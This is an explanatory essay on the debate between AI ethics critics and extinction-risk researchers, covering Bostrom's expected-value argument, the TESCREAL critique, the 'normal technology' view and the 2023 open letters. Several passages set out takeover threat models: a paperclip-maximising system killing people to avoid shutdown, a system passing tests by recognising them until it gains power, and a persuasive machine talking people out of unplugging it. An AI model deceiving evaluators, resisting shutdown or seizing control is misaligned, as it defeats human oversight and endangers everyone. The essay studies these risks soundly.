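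Another reply concerns people with few alternatives, such as someone who cannot afford a doctor and asks a chatbot about a symptom. Bender and Muldowney accept that such needs are real but answer that this does not make the product effective or worth its drawbacks. They are right that needing help does not show that a chatbot provides it. But finding out whether it helps this person requires evidence about results, like the evidence Obermeyer's team gathered on the hospital algorithm. The answer could differ for health advice, essay writing and translation, which is a reason to extend their advice about judging tools separately to the different uses of a chatbot.

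## The argument for putting extinction first, and its critics

Some philosophers argue that preventing human extinction, which has no victims yet, should take priority over harms to identifiable people, such as those the Dutch tax authority wronged and the defendants COMPAS scored. Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024, gave the argument its best-known form. It rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. A second argument is based only on the harm to people alive today. Critics often attack the two together, though an objection can defeat one without affecting the other.

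### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end, or could permanently ruin most of what such life might have achieved.

1. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later human life.
2. There could be at least 10¹⁶ later lives.
3. A life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and it is a loss if a good life never begins.
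4. When results are uncertain, people should multiply the value of each result by its probability and choose the action with the highest total, its expected value.
5. People can act now to make extinction less likely, if only slightly.
6. So even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else they could do.

The figure in the second premise assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century:

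10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Bostrom then supposes that someone lowers the risk by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The expected gain is 100 million lives. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlements and minds that run on computers. He warned donors against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". By this measure, the harm to the roughly 26,000 parents whom the Dutch authority is thought to have wrongly accused is very small compared with the loss of 100 million lives.

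### Counting only people alive today

About eight billion people are alive now. The same multiplication shows how much depends on whether future people count.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, people alive today | Expected lives saved, 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| One thousandth of a percentage point | 80,000 | 100 billion |
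| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

A malaria charity might save 80 lives for less than a million dollars, so Bostrom's tiny reduction in extinction risk is unremarkable if we count only people alive today. But 80 million deaths is about the toll of the Second World War. The argument from people alive today therefore works if the danger is considerable and people can reduce it.

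In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) explains why many safety researchers think the risk of extinction from AI is considerable. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so engineers should be able to build machines that far surpass people at the skills needed to take control, perhaps soon. Unless developers solve alignment, such a machine might have goals that conflict with human welfare.

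Two further claims support this. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because people might turn it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. Häggström accepts that none of this is proven like a theorem, but thinks ignoring it would be foolish.

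Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the chance of extinction far higher. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. A reader who accepts that can put extinction first without relying on expected-value calculations or the interests of future generations.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also justify a large effort to prevent extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Cutting a tenth of a percentage point from the chance that all 340 million Americans die would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth at least $3.4 trillion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a case of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he now finds it "unnecessarily roundabout"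 when the danger threatens people alive today and their families.

### Probabilities too small to estimate

Nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the chance of extinction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a careful calculation may not help. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument:

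P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Suppose physicists calculate the risk as one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake. The second half of the formula could then easily be larger than the first, and the physicists' calculation gives no information about that second half.

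Toby Ord, now a prominent longtermist, was warning against false reassurance, but the formula also undermines tiny estimates of benefit. For example, a campaign's organisers might be 99 per cent sure that it lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸. If they are wrong, it raises the risk by 10⁻⁶, perhaps by provoking a rival to build a dangerous system faster. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or about −10⁻¹⁰, which means the campaign does slight harm on average. A small change in any of these guesses would reverse the answer.

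The number of future lives is also uncertain. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing risk, partly because of how they treat risk that builds up over time. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. If every century carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only about a hundred more. With a billion people in each century, there would be 10¹¹ lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in this century's risk would save about 1,000 expected lives instead of 100 million.

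Longtermists usually reply that the present is especially dangerous, and that a civilisation that survives it could keep the risk very low afterwards. That may be true, but it is a forecast about millions of years, and most of the 100 million lives depend on it.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers that few people who worry about AI rely on tiny odds, and that they generally expect very powerful systems well before 2100. Philosophers do discuss cases in which a minute chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify anything, but mostly as paradoxes to escape. But Gebru, in a discussion hosted by Truthdig, recalled hearing the argument made in earnest more than ten years earlier. Someone told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made preventing it the most important task, because there would be so many people in the future. Anyone who relies on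 a substantial risk avoids the objection about tiny odds, but then has to justify the higher probability.

### Totals and who bears the harm

If one policy carries a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and another will certainly kill 80 million of the poorest, both have an expected toll of 80 million. Many people would think the second policy a special injustice, because a particular group is killed for everyone else's benefit, but the expected toll does not reflect this. Buolamwini and Gebru had found a similar problem with Microsoft's overall error rate, which did not show how many of the mistakes fell on darker-skinned women.

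Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp trace the problem to total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the sum of well-being. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) describes the theory as treating humans as "containers" of value, so that it doesn't matter who gains or loses as long as the total rises.

One could fix the calculation by giving extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. That could change which present harms take priority, but it would make little difference to Bostrom's conclusion. Even if each of the 26,000 Dutch parents counted ten times, the total would be only 260,000, compared with 100 million.

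A more direct reply is that extinction would kill the poor along with everyone else. Häggström speculates that critics who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a risk that affects everyone equally. Even if he is right, explaining why the critics hold their view does not show that it is wrong. The risk is also less equal than it looks, because the owners of AI companies stand to profit from taking it, while billions of people who will share none of the profits would die if it went badly. People concerned mainly with fairness therefore have their own reason to restrain those companies.

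The deepest disagreement is over the third premise, that it is a loss if a good life never begins. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, not because it would prevent future births. On that view, the 10¹⁶ future lives no longer count as a reason to prevent extinction, but the argument based on people alive today remains.

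Brennan objects that common sense already gives weight to future people. Most of the damage from climate change will affect people who are not yet born, and few people would call it unimportant for that reason. But the example supports less than Bostrom needs, because it is consistent to care about a person whose home floods in 2150 and give no weight to the fact that other people will never exist. The person whose home floods will be there to have a complaint, and someone who never exists will not.

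Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, fears that the calculations could justify neglecting or harming people now. Brennan answers that large funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, support both present and future people because the cheapest opportunities in any one area run out. This offers some reassurance about how longtermists behave, but less about the argument, which would favour present people only when good ways to reduce extinction risk had become scarce.

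### Who sets the priorities

Cremer and Kemp both worked in the field when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, she at Bostrom's institute and he at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They thought studying catastrophes was vital, but objected to what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach". That approach combines total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, which can put the far future ahead of the present, and with transhumanism, which favours using technology to go beyond human limits.

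They argue that few people hold these views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Yet the field had gained influence in governments and at the United Nations, and much of its money came from a few very rich people. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned extinction.

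This influence matters because the field's definitions contain a view of what the future should be like. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes humanity never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a sustainable and equal society lasting a billion years without major new technology would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction by nuclear war. Bostrom has also considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Campaigners against police face recognition would have seen the surveillance itself as a danger.

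Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of the far future, and letting a wider public decide which risks are worth taking. In the 2024 version of the work, they add that the elites whose interests the approach serves are also helping to cause existential risk.

In a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer writes that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether that fear was justified. In the comments, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund further criticism, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted retaliation did not speak for the organization. The funders responded far better than Google's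 managers had to Gebru, but a researcher who depends on a few donors may still keep quiet even when nobody has made a threat.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true. One critic replied to Cremer that the paper often asserted its claims without arguing for them, and that it ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a voice in democratic decisions. That difficulty is real, since the future people longtermists want to protect can't vote now. The objection about unrepresentative values is strong when applied to space settlement or a posthuman future, but much weaker when applied to preventing extinction, since, as Cremer and Kemp themselves say, people with many different values want to avoid extinction.

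They also criticised Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for recommending research into aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development. According to Häggström, safety researchers rarely spoke of slowing AI until about 2022, for fear of seeming hostile to technology. Many have since called for it, so this criticism applies less today.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to "improve" the human species, mainly by controlling who had children. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements.

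| Letter | Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human bodies and minds |
| E | Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the 1990s, with hopes of posthuman life in space |
| S | Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself until it far surpasses people |
| C | Cosmism | Settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| R | Rationalism | A community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better |
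| EA | Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Give great weight to effects on the far future |

Transhumanism links research on extinction to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg. Early eugenicists encouraged some people to have more children and others to have fewer. Torres said in Truthdig that a second wave of eugenicists looked to genetic engineering instead, and that modern transhumanists aim to create a superior posthuman species. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by Beard and Torres, describes the first wave of extinction research as explicitly transhumanist.

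Gebru and Torres go further, claiming that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As evidence, Torres has pointed to leading longtermists who cite Charles Murray approvingly. Murray is an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls this reasoning a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical regression, which ProPublica used earlier in the dispute over AI to show that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than similar white defendants. Galton's beliefs give no reason to doubt that result.

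An idea's origins can still suggest where to look for hidden assumptions. None of the six steps in Bostrom's argument ranks some people above others, and the third gives every life equal weight. But he also defines existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction, and writes that permanently losing the chance to transform human nature may count as one. This implies that some kinds of being would be better than present humans. The history of eugenics is a good reason to examine that judgement closely, but it has no bearing on whether a misaligned system could kill eight billion people.

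Another problem with grouping the seven movements together is that it puts people with opposite aims under one label. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of advanced AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan finds the acronym useful for identifying assumptions the two share, including that the future will soon become very strange. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all.

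Torres suspects that safety researchers would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought alignment was solved. Häggström, who rejects most of the TESCREAL critique, concedes that there is some support for this suspicion, because the heads of the leading AI companies endorse warnings about extinction while competing to build more powerful systems. Gebru and Torres accuse the AGI movement of using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Readers can check that charge against the companies' conduct without first deciding what Huxley believed.

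The critics also propose an alternative, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as building well-scoped systems. A program with a defined task is easier to test, as *Gender Shades* showed. Safety researchers have a reason to prefer such programs too, since they fear systems that can do almost anything. Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does.

### AI as normal technology

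In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, with AI the largest contributor. Cremer and Kemp objected that his figure for AI relied on a survey of machine learning researchers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question such estimates in general. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. There are no similar past events and no precise model for extinction by AI, so forecasters give personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more.

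Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. The asteroid YR4 was such a risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, and astronomers had good reason to keep watching YR4 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

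These critics doubt the paperclip story mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. Someone might ask a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

This answers the simplest version of the story, but a more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and protect important infrastructure whatever the system intends. Those defences may work, but a system that passes tests by recognising them looks just like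 a trustworthy one. Safety therefore depends on whether detection improves as fast as the ability to deceive, and gradual adoption alone cannot guarantee that it will.

The two views also lead to conflicting policies. If uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, governments have reason to limit who can build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed to the same weaknesses. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They recommend early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful on either view.

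The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. The group, which forecasts AI progress, expects a profound jump in capabilities to begin within two to ten years. *AI is not normal technology* challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, arguing that events have disproved them or soon will. A failed prediction about persuasion weakens confidence in the limits the essay relies on, though it does not prove that AI will escape control.

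The two sides agree on some points. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, in which they agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe what makes an intervention extraordinary. The education researcher Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, quotes their account: such an intervention tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The last two are good reasons for caution with any emergency power. The first is harder to apply to extinction, because nobody will be left to respond if governments wait until someone demonstrates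 the harm. Waiting for evidence is much more dangerous if a capable system can hide its intentions than if AI failures grow gradually and give warning.

### How present harms could add up

Almost everyone in this debate has pictured an AI catastrophe as a sudden event. Ord wrote that it must be "the decisive moment of human history". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and adds an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI might gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until an event that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

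The harms she has in mind include many that AI ethics researchers already study, such as discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and false information. These harms can make one another worse. For example, people who have lost trust in their government may ignore its warnings during a cyberattack, and the resulting economic damage may reduce trust further.

Supporting the hypothesis requires showing that AI harms outpace repair, not just listing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can absorb a shock of 50 units, AI harms reduce that capacity by 3 units a year, and repairs restore 2. After 30 years the capacity is 20, and a shock of 25, which the society could once have survived, is too much. If repairs restore 3 units a year instead, the capacity stays at 50 and the same shock does no lasting damage.

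The Dutch and Australian scandals are mixed evidence on that question. Both damaged many people's trust in the state, and officials ignored warnings for years. But courts, journalists and public inquiries eventually exposed the schemes, and both governments paid compensation. The accumulative hypothesis would be more convincing with evidence that AI was weakening such institutions, so that the next scandal would take longer to correct.

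Narayanan and Kapoor say the shift in attention they want roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. They worry about inequality, mass surveillance and democratic decline, but think these are unlikely to be existential. They also object that her account still relies largely on attackers, whereas they are concerned with what companies and governments will do in the ordinary pursuit of their interests.

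Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can reconcile researchers in AI ethics with those in AI safety. She cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If present harms can add up to a collapse, Hinton's contrast is too sharp, and safety researchers also have reason to support audits and the right to appeal against automated decisions. But Australia owed Robodebt's victims their money back whether or not the scheme made collapse more likely, and many AI ethics researchers would not want the case for such protections to depend on a forecast of collapse.

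## The open letters of 2023

Before 2023, the argument over extinction took place mostly in philosophy papers, books and blog posts. ChatGPT's success brought it into newspapers and parliaments, and in spring 2023 people on both sides wrote short texts for readers outside the field.

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the harms worth regulating were already happening. In May, signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside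 pandemics and nuclear war.

| | Pause letter | "Stochastic Parrots" reply | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 28 March 2023 (dated 22 March) | 31 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Signatories | 27,565 by 5 May, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell | More than 350, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
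| Harms named | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, concentrated power | Extinction |
| Who is responsible | Laboratories racing one another | Companies that build and deploy the systems | Nobody named |
| Remedy | A pause, then outside audits, new regulators, watermarks, liability and public money for safety research | Disclosure of training data and design, clear labelling of synthetic media, liability for outputs, protection for workers | Make the risk a global priority |

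### Shared demands, different culprits

Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the institute's recommendations and pointed out that they had made some of these themselves in 2021. Both groups wanted people to be able to tell synthetic media from real media and wanted the law to hold developers to account. Both also objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants watched by automated border systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots.

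Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the Future of Life Institute's letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", which is too strong. The institute had asked whether machines should flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and synthetic media is on Gebru and colleagues' own list of harms. But the institute presented this as a choice that society faced, named nobody whom AI had already hurt, and did not mention data workers or artists.

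The Future of Life Institute published a longer answer on the same day as the reply. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) calls discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental harm deeply concerning, and describes present and future risks as "not mutually exclusive challenges". The open letter itself does not mention discrimination or environmental harm.

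The two groups differed more over why companies were moving so fast. The institute described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and believed the laboratories would like to pause but feared losing ground to competitors. If so, a joint public commitment would let each of them pause. Gebru and colleagues described the race as a series of decisions "driven by the profit motive". On that view, the companies have no wish to stop, so only regulation will slow them. They also rejected the institute's hope that a pause would give society time to adapt, because they thought people should decide what to build instead of adjusting to whatever a few companies had chosen.

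The reply attacks the institute for supporting longtermism and for its supposed vision of posthumans colonising space. That criticism may apply to the institute, but the letter describes dangers to people alive today and doesn't rely on longtermism.

### The complaint about hype

The pause letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work in the footnote is "Stochastic Parrots". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that a citation meant only that the cited authors endorsed the sentence citing them. But "Stochastic Parrots" had argued in 2021 that language models do not understand language, and its authors, who rejected the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", did not endorse even that sentence.

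Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the institute also cited, had a similar objection. She had argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so.

Gebru and colleagues thought that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" were harmful because people who imagine a mind behind ChatGPT trust its answers too readily and may blame the program for harm that its builders caused. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

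The institute's sources gave the critics some support. For its claim that AI was becoming human-competitive, the institute cited research from companies that were selling the technology. One source was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the other was a study by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

In its defence, the institute said that AI could already compete with people on many tasks, that leading laboratories openly aimed to build systems matching the best humans at almost everything, and that no law of nature ruled this out. It admitted it might be wrong about how soon they would succeed. It added that anyone who still thought this was hype could worry about misuse. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model designed to find medicines could propose biochemical weapons.

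The institute has proved more accurate than its critics about AI's capabilities. By 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, "human-competitive" was a modest description of what AI could do in mathematics. The critics' point about accountability still holds, because a company is just as answerable for a powerful product as for a weak one. The institute had also called for liability for harm caused by AI.

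### Do warnings of doom advertise the product?

Some critics go further and argue that such warnings work as advertising. On their account, saying that software might one day end civilisation makes it seem capable to customers and valuable to investors. Since the danger comes from future models, it need not deter anyone from buying the current one. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to spread fake news and spam (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). It released the model later that year, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

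The charge fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter, which called for a pause that would have stopped them from training their next models. However, many other signatories of the statement had nothing to sell, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and academics who study pandemics. Meta also builds advanced AI and could have benefited from any good publicity the statement brought, but none of its leaders had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

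By April 2026 parts of the industry treated such warnings as a threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that viral videos about AI's dangers could cause trouble for Silicon Valley-backed political groups that wanted few restrictions. Some of the video makers had taken part in an eight-week fellowship that required them to devote 60 per cent of their posts to AI's effects on society, from lost jobs to catastrophe. So campaigners were promoting the warnings too, for reasons opposed to the companies'.

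A company's motive for giving a warning is a good reason to look for evidence from people outside the company, but it does not show whether the warning is true. Whether such warnings also draw attention away from present harms is a separate question that requires data on news coverage, funding and laws.

Musk attracted a different suspicion, that he wanted rivals to stop while he caught up. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the month the letter appeared. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. But the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* puts the foundation's 2021 contribution at about €3.5 million.

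### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

In early May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google after more than ten years there so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Tapper asked whether he wished he had supported earlier whistleblowers, such as Gebru, more. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

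Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out while he held a powerful position at Google. Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a military drone contract. She says the company forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. Her criticism of Hinton was harsher than Mitchell's. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said she had not seen him at any of the rallies or heard him object when Google punished people for raising concerns.

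Whittaker also questioned whose existence Hinton had in mind. The harms Gebru described fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She understood his remark as "Those aren't existential to me", said by a rich man whose position only a superintelligent machine could threaten.

Hinton later clarified his view to Rolling Stone India. He still thought the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but said these were "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He had not commented on Gebru's departure because he had never dealt with her at Google and colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

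Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to the whole species, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives of particular people. Someone who loses medical cover because of an automated decision, as Omega Young did in Indiana, faces an existential threat in Whittaker's sense but not in Hinton's. Both uses can be right, and choosing between them does not settle which danger deserves more effort.

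Neither Whittaker's remarks about Hinton's wealth nor her argument that language models show no sign of consciousness bears on whether he is right about the danger. Hinton feared machines that were good at persuasion, whether or not they felt anything. He compared people dealing with such a machine to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and does not realise they could refuse both. Whittaker answered that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton would reply that a sufficiently persuasive machine might talk them out of it.

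Her complaint about solidarity is harder to answer. Conflicting accounts from colleagues might explain why he did not take sides over Gebru's dismissal, but not why he said so little about the harms Gebru had studied. He was among the most respected people in the field and had far less to lose than she did.

### Who signed and who refused

The signatures don't reliably show what people believed, and some were fake. Pranksters added the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, to the pause letter before the institute tightened its checks.

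Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but wanted technology leaders to say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators and about companies releasing products they did not understand, all of which he called "just bad engineering."

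These 37 people chose to reply, so their views may not match those of the thousands who signed. But their replies show that some people signed because of present harms, including several that Gebru and colleagues had listed. Few mentioned the environment, which had been a main concern of "Stochastic Parrots".

Several people who feared extinction refused to sign the pause letter. Hinton told CNN that if Americans stopped, people in China would not. He did sign the extinction statement, and he hoped the two countries could cooperate against an AI takeover because it would be bad for both. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Nate Soares, his later co-author, signed the letter.

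Another objection came from people who wanted more alignment research. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on, so they produced theory and toy examples that achieved little. A pause might put them back in that position. The argument is stronger against a long pause than against the one the institute proposed, which would have left researchers free to study GPT-4.

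Some people associated with work on present harms also signed the extinction statement, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Marian Croak, who had taken charge of Google's responsible AI work after Gebru's departure. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the center's press release that governments and companies should confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation.

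Because the statement was a single sentence, people with different views could easily sign it and misread one another. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained within days that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war but paid too little attention to the word "extinction". The press release presented the signatories as a coalition "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems.

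### What became of the demands

No major laboratory paused. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained models more powerful than GPT-4. The institute had asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop voluntarily, but none did. It had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Unlike those biologists, the institute was asking others to stop work, and the companies it asked were competing with one another.

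Its demand that governments track powerful systems had more success. Mitchell had complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute suggested measuring the computation used in training. Governments adopted the same measure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

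The institute and its critics both called for labels on AI-generated content, and that demand has made progress. China has required such labels since September 2025, and the AI Act includes a similar duty. Disclosure has advanced less. Europe requires only summaries of training content, and developers describe their models' design to regulators rather than the public.

The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although the institute had supported the proposal. The AI Act does not cover the pay or conditions of people who label data and filter outputs. Gebru and colleagues wanted affected people to have a say but did not propose how, which makes this aim harder to assess.

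Governments have given extinction more attention, beginning with a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and several have created bodies to test advanced models. But no treaty restricts advanced AI the way treaties restrict nuclear weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

The campaigners' demands grew. In October 2025 the institute backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was strong public support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* cites the campaign's polling, in which 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent preferred the status quo. A new call for a slowdown followed in September 2026.

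The Future of Life Institute has also taken up the kind of harms its critics accused it of ignoring. According to the institute, Florida's governor directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for families to report harm from AI companion apps.

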